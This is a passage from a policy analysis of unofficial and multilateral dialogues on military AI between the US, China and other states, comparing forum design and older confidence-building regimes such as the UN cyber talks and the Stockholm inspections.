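| Singapore conference | Closest to 1.5, since a government hosts it | Over 100 experts from 11 countries in 2025 | April 2025, May 2026 | Research priorities |

There are fewer separate conversations than entries in the list. The Tsinghua centre is the Chinese partner in two of the series, and Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in the Thailand meeting, was already discussing a code of conduct with Chinese experts in about 2020. When two series reach the same conclusion, it may be because some of the same people attended both.

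### Choosing people and setting rules

A cycle of talks starts with choosing the participants. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws advice for organisers from earlier unofficial diplomacy. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. The paper suggests inviting people who want to solve the problem, meeting somewhere fairly neutral such as Singapore or Switzerland, and including participants from third countries so that the talks look less like a contest between two powers. Participants should also know how little influence their counterparts have. Otherwise, an American who hears a Chinese professor argue for restraint may feel deceived if the professor's university then signs a weapons contract.

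Organisers then need topics on which the two sides might agree. Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) searched for these systematically in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Guest and his co-authors would steer scientists away from military uses, because people tend to treat national security as a contest that one side must lose. This advice may suit computer scientists better than retired officers. Brookings and Tsinghua chose military AI for their dialogue, and their participants discussed nuclear weapons in their first attempt at a scenario exercise.

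Critics complain that the same people keep coming back, but organisers partly intend this. Kahl praised the "consistent teams" at the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, and the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists Yao as a signatory to the statements from each of the first three rounds. If two teams of ten meet 14 times and nobody leaves, they form at most 100 relationships between the teams, each lasting all 14 meetings. If each team instead replaces half its members before every new meeting, 1,075 pairs meet at least once, but three-quarters of the pairs at any meeting after the first are strangers. A stable group will probably have franker conversations, but fewer people in either capital will have taken part in them. The Tsinghua centre reduces this problem by consulting a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round.

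Most organisers use some form of the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams were stricter and published nothing about their talks for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, thinks the silence took pressure off the participants, and also credits dinners and private conversations. When the pandemic forced the talks online, the participants already knew each other.

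Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how AI fails, which Meserole considers among the most useful things they did. Some people in each country were arguing that the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead, so their own side had to hurry too. Chinese experts undercut that argument by describing in a memo the same weaknesses that worried the Americans. But the memo only showed what a group of experts understood, and the people who decide how fast an army adopts AI may not have read it.

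### Scenarios and definitions

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote many of the exercises for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks and left it unclear in them which country had caused each accident. At in-person meetings, American and Chinese participants sometimes played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed which dangers each side feared most. She also found that the games exposed disagreements and misunderstandings as well as shared fears.

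The exercise with the clearest results came from the series that met in Thailand in May 2024. In the scenario, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", hits an aircraft and kills the other country's pilot. The country that owns the weapon then has to show that an algorithm made the mistake. The players quickly saw that neither government would believe such a claim unless the other's army had tested the weapon carefully and could document the tests. The former senior official told DefenseScoop that this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles.

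The group then drafted standards for testing and for accident investigations. The same year, the INHR paper recommended that governments consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents", along with testing under realistic conditions and publishing parts of their procedures. DefenseScoop does not name INHR, but this was probably the same project, given the timing and subject. If so, participants developed practical advice for defence ministries from an invented accident. No government has announced adopting the paper.

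Participants in the China-Europe meetings considered less dramatic cases. In one, a ship's AI adviser mistakes a civilian vessel for a military one, and the countries involved have no common procedure for contacting each other. The participants recommended confidence-building measures in stages, beginning with technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems and leaving the question of hostile intentions until last.

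Definitions caused more trouble than the participants had expected. Shanahan said the two sides had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. China had told the CCW in 2018 that, among other criteria, a weapon counted as a lethal autonomous weapon only if nobody could stop it once it had started. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, which also covers weapons that an operator can override. A drone with a stop button could therefore be an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not the Chinese one, and the two countries might support the same ban while understanding it to cover very different weapons.

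Brookings and Tsinghua each published their own list of terms rather than try to settle such differences, so readers could see where the meanings diverged. The American glossary appeared in August 2024 and gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS published its *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* in 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, each side defined nine terms from 20 proposals, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

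None of these definitions is official, and the American ones come largely from documents that were already public. The Chinese glossary may be more useful to foreigners because, as Schneider said in January 2025, China had not yet published military AI policies comparable to the American ones.

### Reporting back

Before the Thailand meeting, the American participants met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant said former officials also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Americans hope their Chinese counterparts report back to their own officials, but they cannot be sure.

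There is some reason to think that the results of these dialogues reach governments. The Tsinghua centre says it does research for China's foreign ministry, among others. In a joint summary, it and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also recommend inviting defence and foreign ministry officials to observe future meetings, partly to help the results reach policy. That would move the China-Europe series towards track 1.5. The recommendation also suggests that reporting to officials afterwards had not been enough.

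R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, defends them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He argues that officials lack the time to hold 100 hours of talks or write a 50-page study on every problem, so they rely on outsiders to explore the options. He says these groups offer better ideas, but does not claim they have more access than diplomats.

A new round of talks may make no more progress than the last. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China centre, said some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others suddenly achieved a lot. Xiao found talks harder after new American sanctions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) praised the approach in Sisson's paper, from the same publication, on which kinds of military AI to govern first, but warned that strategic rivalry still hindered real dialogue. The teams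 kept meeting through two changes of American president, which at least shows that the series does not depend on one administration.

### Deniability

Officials who attend track 1.5 meetings in a personal capacity can speak more freely than they could in official talks. If a Chinese delegate told a UN meeting that an army drone often misidentifies vehicles in heavy rain, the remark would become a national admission, and the delegate would probably be fired. A Chinese colonel at a track 1.5 meeting could admit the same thing, or ask whether the Americans would accept a limit that Beijing has not approved. If the idea went badly, the government could say that the colonel was speaking privately. Edelman counts this "total deniability" among the main advantages of unofficial talks.

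The frankness can be unpleasant. According to the former senior official, a Chinese participant in a discussion of acceptable error rates suggested a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The remark would have caused a diplomatic incident at the UN, but in a closed room the Americans could argue with him. They still could not tell whether he was making a bad joke or revealing how Chinese officers think about risk.

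Deniability also makes an offer less convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50 percent chance that a government is trustworthy. A trustworthy government would publicly offer to limit an AI weapon 60 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one only 30 percent, because withdrawing the offer later would embarrass it. After a public offer, the observer would raise the estimate to 67 percent. If a retired general privately proposes the same limit, the government risks little embarrassment. A trustworthy government might allow that 80 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 70 percent, so the observer would raise the estimate only to 53 percent.

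Private talks are therefore better suited to working out an offer than to making it. Once the two groups know which limit both governments might accept, officials can propose it publicly and stake their reputations on it. Deniable talks can also convey facts, such as how a sensor fails, that are useful no matter who provides them, as long as someone can check them.

Organisers have reason to restrict technical details. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* warns that participants could disclose capabilities their governments want kept confidential. Guest and his co-authors recommend guidelines against sharing technical specifics, partly because companies and laboratories that fear leaks will not let their staff attend. But participants who follow this advice also omit the details that would be hardest to fake.

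The former senior US official assumed that every meeting included someone who was there to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that an intelligence report would reach Beijing faster. This reasoning is fair when the message is that American engineers take accidents seriously, but not if a participant lets slip how a particular weapon works. An intelligence service will also discount a message it believes the Americans wanted it to hear.

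Guest and his co-authors expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average, and note that this may limit what they can say. They also describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a quasi-government organisation. The academy was a partner in the second IDAIS round, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. At the 2025 Brookings webinar, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), while Xiao said Chinese experts fiercely disagreed. Asked about an arms race, Lu said China was restraining itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether he was following instructions or giving his own opinion.

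The Americans were cautious as well. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches differed, there was a silence before Schneider said that nobody there could speak directly for either military. This was a public event, so the private sessions may well be franker. Participants who speak under instruction can also be useful. They reveal less about private doubts, but are more likely to be reporting to someone with authority, as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were.

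### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco that their governments should talk about AI. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop, "with some degree of confidence", that AI would not have been on the leaders' list without earlier track 2 talks, which had made officials on both sides comfortable with the subject. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which the organisers published through Brookings in April 2024, listed topics for the coming official talks, including human oversight of military systems and attacks on hospitals and power grids.

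The officials met in Geneva on 14 May. According to China-US Focus, they were due to share their approaches to AI risks and governance, especially the safety of advanced systems. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing complained about American restrictions on its technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" and said they had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

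This counts against the larger claims for track 2. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times and had said they were helping to prepare the way for direct talks between the governments. If their knowledge had reached the officials who went to Geneva, they should at least have known what the other side wanted to discuss. The teams may have done more to get AI onto the agenda than to prepare the officials to discuss it.

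### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Kahl said that this principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. The organisers' article of April 2024 had already reported a common understanding that people must keep control of, and responsibility for, the "final decision to use nuclear weapons". Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* had also called, more generally, for safeguards on AI in nuclear command. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped to pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks.

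But the United States had adopted the principle two years before Lima. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed it to keeping a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. On 2 May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to join them. Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office when it produced the 2022 review, so he may have brought the American position into the dialogue rather than taken it from there.

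The Americans therefore needed no persuading, so any effect the dialogue had would have come mainly from influencing Beijing. China had declined to endorse a similar principle at the Seoul summit in September 2024 but agreed to this one with Biden two months later. The Tsinghua participants may have reassured their foreign ministry that the Americans were not setting a trap. China may also have decided that the promise would constrain it little, or wanted a success at Xi's last meeting with Biden.

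The order of events does little to show which explanation is right. Suppose an observer puts the chance that the dialogue influenced the statement at 30 percent. If it did, participants almost certainly discussed the principle beforehand, say with a probability of 95 percent. If it did not, they probably discussed it anyway, say with a probability of 80 percent, because it was already American policy and an obvious point of agreement. Learning that they had discussed it raises the observer's estimate only to 34 percent. For an unusual idea, such as a particular procedure for investigating AI accidents, the chance that they had discussed it by coincidence might be 10 percent, and the estimate would rise to 80 percent.

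The wording of the Lima statement is slightly better evidence that the track 2 talks influenced it. Like the Brookings and Tsinghua version, the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 American policy also covers the information that a president receives. A negotiator could have taken the narrower wording from the track 2 groups, or China could have refused anything broader.

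Stronger evidence would be a Chinese ministry paper that drew on the talks, or an official who recalled changing position after a briefing. Researchers could also list everything the participants agreed before 2024 and see how much of it governments later adopted. For example, the same April article reported agreement that AI weapons should obey international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and other groups had proposed a code of conduct. Organisers naturally mention the idea that the presidents took up, but without the full list, outsiders cannot tell whether that success was typical or whether one idea among many happened to match policy.

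Secrecy makes it difficult to research whether these talks influence governments. A government that insists on deniability cannot easily credit the people whose idea it used, and the organisers' evidence that anyone listened is mostly private. Judging by the public evidence, the Brookings-Tsinghua talks probably made the principle more familiar to some Chinese officials, but there is no good reason to think that the statement would have failed without them. The principle has wide support. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in July 2026 that countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear command, according to the South China Morning Post.

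### After the change of president

The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Lima statement, but it has done little to build on it. In December 2025 it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on human control of nuclear command systems. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre still treated the statement as a "solid foundation" in June 2026. He suggested that the two governments ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and thought Trump's wish to be seen as a peacemaker might help. Britain and France had already made the commitment, so the two governments would mainly need to persuade Russia.

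Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen suggests that the principle of human control may have survived the change of president and now cover more than nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement may also be new and unrelated to Lima, since the principle is simple enough for two leaders to arrive at more than once. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

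The officials handling AI have changed too. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the two governments held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism in September 2026. The Americans who went to Thailand in 2024 had briefed the Pentagon, but Treasury and commerce officials now lead the talks. Participants in the security dialogues may have to explain to these officials what they have learned over seven years.

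## Wide membership against depth of exchange

The Brookings-Tsinghua talks involve two countries, while the UN General Assembly has 193 members. A government will usually prefer a small meeting when it wants frank answers about another country's software, but often a large one when it wants a say in the rules.

### What each added state changes

New members bring knowledge that the founders lack. An army that fights insurgents in the Sahel knows things about cheap drones that planners in Washington and Beijing may not. Wide membership also gives a forum legitimacy, because nobody can easily dismiss its results as a private arrangement. But every new delegation needs time to speak, may disclose what it hears, and under a consensus rule can block the outcome.

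The table compares meetings of three sizes. It assumes six hours of talks a day for three days, with the time shared equally among delegations. The last two rows use invented probabilities and assume that each delegation has a 1 percent chance of leaking a confidence and a 98 percent chance of accepting a given text, whatever the others do.

| | 2 states | 20 states | 193 states |
|---|---|---|---|
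| Pairs of states | 1 | 190 | 18,528 |
| Speaking time for each | 9 hours | 54 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Chance that a confidence leaks | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| Chance that nobody blocks the text | 96% | 67% | 2% |

If every pair of states talked for one minute, one pair at a time, 20 states would need a little over three hours and 193 would need nearly 13 days.

Most of those 18,528 pairs have no reason to fear each other's AI, so the count exaggerates the problem. The nine states with nuclear weapons form only 36 pairs, and some of those are allies. The last row is also too pessimistic, because states do not decide independently and a small one rarely blocks a text alone. If each of the 128 parties to the CCW independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting a text, all of them would agree only about 8 percent of the time. Yet The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that they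 reached consensus that September, partly by deleting what the United States and Russia would not accept, which left a thinner text.

### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) note that many international organisations begin with few members and expand later. They argue that this can be a rational way to get deeper cooperation.

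Their reasoning can be illustrated with eleven states, numbered from most to least willing to accept a strict limit. If all eleven choose one limit by majority vote, they get the limit that state 6 wants, because it is in the middle. If only states 1 to 5 join, they get the stricter limit that state 3 wants.

The founders can then admit others without losing much. Suppose loosening the limit takes a two-thirds majority. States 6, 7 and 8 can join one at a time without changing the limit, because the members who want a looser one are still short of two-thirds. They have enough votes only when state 9 joins. So eight states end up with a stricter rule than all eleven would have chosen together, if the newcomers would rather accept it than stay outside.

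Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, attributes the trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. He also examines a model by London, Slantchev and Stone, which produces a similar trade-off when a leading state asks every member for the same share of its national income. Small states won't pay as large a share as big ones, so the leader excludes some of them.

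Many agreements have no such requirement. The Kyoto Protocol set different limits on greenhouse gases for different countries. In Gilligan's model, a proposer offers each invited state its own level, and they bargain until all of them accept. A reluctant state can then join on easy terms without loosening anyone else's, so the others gain nothing by leaving it out and lose its contribution.

The history of trade agreements partly supports each side. Gilligan points out that the founders of the GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, invited states widely and took in some of the most protectionist countries in the world. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade among members most when members were fewest, and that the effect eventually became too small to detect. This does not quite refute Gilligan, because the average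 effect could have fallen if the newcomers changed little, even if the founders cooperated as much as ever.

Whether wide membership limits the depth of exchange in forums on military AI depends on what members are supposed to do. Each state can report on its weapons reviews in as much detail as it likes, so a cautious state does no harm by joining. But a shared definition of an autonomous weapon has to be acceptable to every member, and every delegation in a plenary hears the same statements. An American engineer might tell a British colleague, but not a Russian one, how a targeting system fails in fog, and will probably tell neither if both are in the room. Speakers in a large meeting therefore tend to say only what they would tell the listener they trust least.

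### Starting with the rivals

The argument for starting with wide membership is that rivals need to build trust more than allies do. In the assurance game described earlier, a state holds back its weapon once it thinks the chance that its rival is trustworthy is at least two-thirds. Two rivals whose estimates rise from 0.6 to 0.7 will therefore stop deploying, while allies already at 0.9 will behave no differently at 0.95. A club of committed states would spend most of its meetings reassuring allies who already trust each other enough to hold back.

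Members of a club also have trouble restraining themselves while a rival stays outside. Gilligan observes that a state can have only one stockpile of biological weapons, so it cannot keep a small one for fellow members and a large one for everybody else. The same is true of an army's drones. Russia, for example, never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and several of Russia's neighbours decided in 2025 to leave it.

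A state may also see rules as hostile if it had no part in writing them. China took no part in negotiating the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and for years denounced it as a device of the two superpowers. China joined in 1992, so a state that is absent at first may still join later, but 24 years is a long delay for rules on software. Russia, which was not invited to the REAIM summits, has made similar complaints about them.

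Downs and his co-authors would pick the states most willing to cooperate, which makes sense for cutting pollution. To build trust, though, organisers should probably pick the few states that most fear each other, and keep the meeting small so that they can speak candidly. The US-China incident channel fits this description. A larger body could then take up whatever the rivals are willing to share.

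### Consensus and majority votes

A forum's decision rule affects who attends as well as which proposals pass. A government that can block a decision risks little by attending, and it needs to send people who know the subject to use its veto well. The large American team at the CCW in 2026 is an example. The consensus rule protects reluctant powers, and in return other states can hear and question their objections.

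A consensus rule causes delay and often leads to weaker texts. A major power may also attend mainly to block proposals, so its presence is not much evidence of good will.

Majority voting lets states go ahead when others object. The Assembly's disarmament committee could pass its October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons whether or not the United States and Russia supported it, but a majority can be small. In November, another committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 43 percent of participating states supported it, and both the United States and the European Union objected.

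States that lose a vote in a forum have no more reason to change their conduct than before. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. Supporters think the ban will make these weapons less respectable over time, but it has not given the nuclear powers any new information about one another.

Consensus is usually the better rule for building trust between rivals, since the rivals have to take part, while majority voting is better for quickly making rules that most states want. The CCW makes the choice a little less stark, because its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and a state can accept some and decline others. That does not help if a single party blocks a new protocol, as could happen in 2028.

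### What different regions worry about

Wide membership changes the agenda too. At the five regional consultations of 2025, participants shared many concerns but ranked them differently, as UNIDIR reported.

| Region and place | What participants stressed |
|---|---|
| Africa (Nairobi) | AI reaching insurgents and other armed groups |
| West Asia and the Middle East (Islamabad) | AI in nuclear command, and faster escalation from conventional to nuclear war |
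| Latin America and the Caribbean (New York) | Preventing risks, and the non-combat work of armed forces |
| Europe and North America (Geneva) | Growing demand for rapid production, linked to the war in Ukraine |
| Asia-Pacific (Seoul) | Missing voices, especially the Pacific islands, and a shortage of funds |

UNIDIR does not name the states behind most of these views or count them, so the table gives only a rough picture, but it suggests that many governments are not mainly worried about American or Chinese intentions. Participants in several regions thought that conflicts involving armed groups threatened them more than wars between states. Confidence-building measures between governments do little about armed groups that buy their drones online.

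Some of the differences are about principle rather than ranking. Several Latin American states objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" at all. Some also disliked the passage on nuclear weapons in REAIM's Seoul text because they feared it could make the weapons seem legitimate in a region that has banned them. Participants elsewhere saw human control of nuclear weapons as an easy place to start. A forum that includes everyone may therefore have to drop a topic that matters greatly to two nuclear rivals because a third state objects to the wording on principle.

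The consultations also suggest that a missing signature should barely change a rival's opinion of a state. Many states that did not endorse the Seoul text kept coming to the meetings. Some had no national policy to check the text against, and a few said they first saw it at the summit. Such states might have declined to sign however careful they were with their weapons.

### What attendance costs

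The right to attend is less useful to a government with too few staff to exercise it. In 2026 a diplomat covering military AI could have spent two days at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, ten with the CCW's expert group, three at the Assembly's exchanges, two at the UNIDIR conference that followed them and five at the CCW's review conference. These meetings total 22 working days, not counting the preparatory committee or the weeks of the disarmament committee in New York. In a small mission the same person may also cover several other UN groups. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" and says that states of all sizes find it hard to take part properly.

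States face obstacles to taking part besides money. Participants told UNIDIR about visa problems and the reliance on English. In some governments no ministry was clearly responsible for the subject, and inviting two ministries at once had caused tension between them. Officials changed posts and took their knowledge with them. Several states said they would put the UN first when they could not afford every meeting.

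It is easier to fund delegates' travel than to supply expertise. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, argues that states need to do more than attend and make a statement to take part meaningfully. Most will buy military AI instead of building it, and she wants them to be able to find out who can update a system remotely, which country's laws bind the supplier and whether they may audit it. She proposes a basic package for all states, including model contract clauses, templates for incident reports and practice exercises, none of which would require anyone to disclose sensitive capabilities.

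Argüello's first aim here is predictability, and she does not want to force trust where none exists. But expertise does affect trust, because a delegation that cannot tell a serious test report from a worthless one has no reason to change its mind after reading either. Training small states will not reassure the United States or China, but it could give both a more critical audience and so make empty assurances slightly riskier to offer.

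Small delegations also make it harder to divide a large meeting into smaller groups. If a forum splits into four technical groups that meet at the same time, each discussion gets deeper, but a delegation of one misses three of them. A chair could hold the groups one after another, but the session would be longer and more expensive.

### One working group or several forums

Just Security supports the single open-ended working group that many states asked for in June, if it sticks to specific topics. One calendar would help small missions, and one secretariat could keep the records. Just Security rejects the objection that a body without the United States would not be universal, arguing that universality depends on whether every state may take part and that Washington could join later.

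That definition of universality is fair, but trust between states depends on which states attend. Relying on a single forum also risks losing everything at once. Suppose that any forum has a 30 percent chance of collapsing within five years. If states use three forums that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in that time is under 3 percent.

In practice, one event can weaken several forums at once. The change of government in Washington in 2025 weakened the American declaration, REAIM and the Assembly's exchanges, but American diplomats kept coming to the CCW. If states had merged all their talks into an Assembly working group in 2024, those diplomats would probably have had no UN meeting on military AI where they still felt obliged to explain themselves. Keeping several forums guards against that loss, which matters more than the tidiness of merging them.

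Having several forums lets each state choose the one that suits it. The United States and Russia favour venues where they have a veto, while supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can look to the General Assembly, where they would win a vote. Just Security expected Austria, which sponsors the Assembly's resolution on these weapons, to wait for the CCW's decision in November before choosing whether to seek a new process in New York.

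The option of negotiating elsewhere can put pressure on a state that blocks agreement. In 1996 the CCW's parties restricted landmines further but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, so the stronger rule covered fewer of the states that mattered most. A government that blocks a text on autonomous weapons today knows this could happen again and may accept a weak accord to keep the talks where it has a veto.

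When there are several venues, a government can also excuse itself from answering a question by saying that it belongs elsewhere, which is always possible to claim. The United States said this when it explained its vote in 2025. Other states can test such a claim by seeing whether the government goes to the venue it recommends and answers questions there.

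## What older security forums show about lasting effects

The first REAIM summit took place less than four years ago, and China and the United States agreed on their AI incident channel only in September 2026. Older forums on cyber operations, troop movements and encounters between warships have been through wars, changes of government and deliberate violations. After a crisis, officials may keep meeting, armed forces may keep following the agreed practice, and governments may keep believing in each other's good faith, but any one of these can end while the others continue.

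### Twenty-two years of cyber talks

Russia put cyber security on the UN General Assembly's agenda in 1998, and the first group of governmental experts on the subject began work in 2004. Five more groups followed, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The fourth of the six had members from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, and agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms. One norm is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid.

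On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all its members to follow the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

The fifth group broke down in June 2017. Its members could not agree whether to write that the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations. Cuba objected that this would turn cyberspace into a battlefield, while the American expert complained that some governments wanted to act there without limits. Days later, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Western governments again blamed Russia.

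The talks recovered. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival bodies, an expert group proposed by the United States and an open-ended working group proposed by Russia, and both reached consensus in 2021. A second working group held 11 sessions between 2021 and 2025, and Russia invaded Ukraine soon after the first. EU Cyber Direct's *All's not quiet on the western front* describes how European delegations confronted the Russians at the February 2025 session over cyberattacks, including one that had closed Slovakia's land registry. Russia's diplomats kept attending, and in July the group agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

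Several governments joined the consensus with reservations. According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), the United States dissociated itself from passages on gender and development goals, and Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application of international law" to cyberspace. The German foreign-policy institute DGAP points out that every state had accepted in 2021 that international law applies to cyberspace, yet within four years Russia, China and nine other states had repeatedly questioned whether it applies at all.

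The new body's organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that states adopted one without objection when the first substantive plenary opened on 20 July. That week, several delegations warned that AI makes attacks faster and easier to carry out. Two smaller groups on particular topics are due to begin work on 7 December.

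Cyber operations continued throughout. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had spent years inside American power and water systems, which Beijing denies. Hiding code in a grid does not damage it, so a state can prepare an attack without clearly breaking the 2015 norm. Meyer (2026) writes in *Global Cyber Security* that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the work on norms.

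Nobody can count the attacks that governments called off because of the norms, so the record does not prove the norms useless. They also give states a common standard to cite when they accuse one another. But a planner who took the 2015 agreement to mean that power grids were safe would have been wrong within months. The meetings continued after the breakdown of 2017 and the invasion of 2022, but there is little sign that they made the main rivals trust one another more.

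### Who answers the contact directory

The second working group also adopted eight voluntary confidence-building measures. Most involve holding talks, sharing documents or training people. The most practical is a directory in which each state names a diplomat and a technical team for others to contact about a cyber incident. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the idea to the expert report of 2013. In 2022, states agreed to set up the directory, and the UN launched it on 9 May 2024, 11 years after the report.

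Dominioni thinks the directory succeeded partly because it was modest. Governments resisted anything that seemed to infringe on their sovereignty, including disclosure of their cyber capabilities, compulsory forms for messages and a council to judge who had carried out an attack. They also resisted tests and exercises at first, but accepted them once they became ways to make the directory work. The UN now occasionally emails the contacts and asks them to reply within 24 hours. It held the first simulation exercise in March 2025, and Canada said in July 2026 that a second would follow in the autumn.

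The directory's growth has slowed. It had 92 states at its launch and 116 by February 2025, according to Digital Watch, but only about 120 that October, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025). Russia put the number at 125 in July 2026. At that number, only 42 percent of all possible pairs among the 193 states can reach each other through the directory.

The best public evidence of how states use the directory is an automatic transcript of the July plenary, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Russia complained that some capitals ignore its requests for political reasons, and that some of the listed contacts have no authority to help. Germany said it kept receiving identical messages from a state that is not identified in the transcript, even after the German cyber security agency had confirmed receipt and referred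 the sender to another authority.

These examples show that somebody is using the directory, but they are complaints. Tonga credited established relationships with its partners for the help it got after an attack on its health system in 2025. South Africa asked governments to share success stories. Some may remain untold, since a government that stopped an attack with a rival's help might prefer not to say so.

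The complaints also reflect a disagreement about the directory's purpose. Russia, which takes credit for proposing it, describes it as an alternative to public accusations. According to the United Nations, Britain told the plenary that a state may choose not to use the directory when an attack is clearly part of a deliberate campaign by another government, and that the directory does not affect a state's right to accuse. When a government accused of an attack asks for the technical evidence, the recipient cannot easily tell whether that government wants to investigate or to learn how its hackers were caught. Small states also worry about the workload. Kiribati pointed out that every message takes up the time of the few people who defend its networks.

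The Dominican Republic wants the UN to share figures on how states respond to the tests, and Russia wants states to know the results so that they can deal with contacts who don't respond. Sharing the results would be an easy way to find out whether states are keeping up the practice, but it would show little about whether they are acting in good faith.

Governments may still prefer a channel they already know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hotlines for the Digital Age* describes how the Biden administration raised ransomware attacks with Moscow through channels the two countries had built for nuclear crises.

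### Inspectors at the exercise

European governments have exchanged notice of military exercises for half a century. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a state was supposed to give 21 days' notice of an exercise with more than 25,000 troops, but nobody could check compliance. In September 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule in Poland, the Soviet Union assembled about 100,000 troops near the Polish border for an exercise called Zapad-81. It gave advance notice but left out the number of troops. The United States protested but could do little more.

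The Stockholm agreement of 1986 was much stricter. States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to those with at least 17,000 troops. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection, and the host could refuse only if it had already accepted three that year. The inspectors had to be in the area within 36 hours. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections on its soil for decades, but in August 1987 it let American officers inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

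Soviet consent to inspections by foreign officers at a day and a half's notice was real evidence that Moscow was not planning a surprise attack, because a government preparing one would have found such inspections dangerous. But Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policy. The inspections helped other governments see that change, and there is less reason to think they caused it.

The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of data on forces and visits to check them. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, members made more than 1,500 flights over one another's territory in unarmed aircraft, and any member could buy copies of the photographs. This let countries without satellites check a neighbour's claims without depending on an ally's intelligence.

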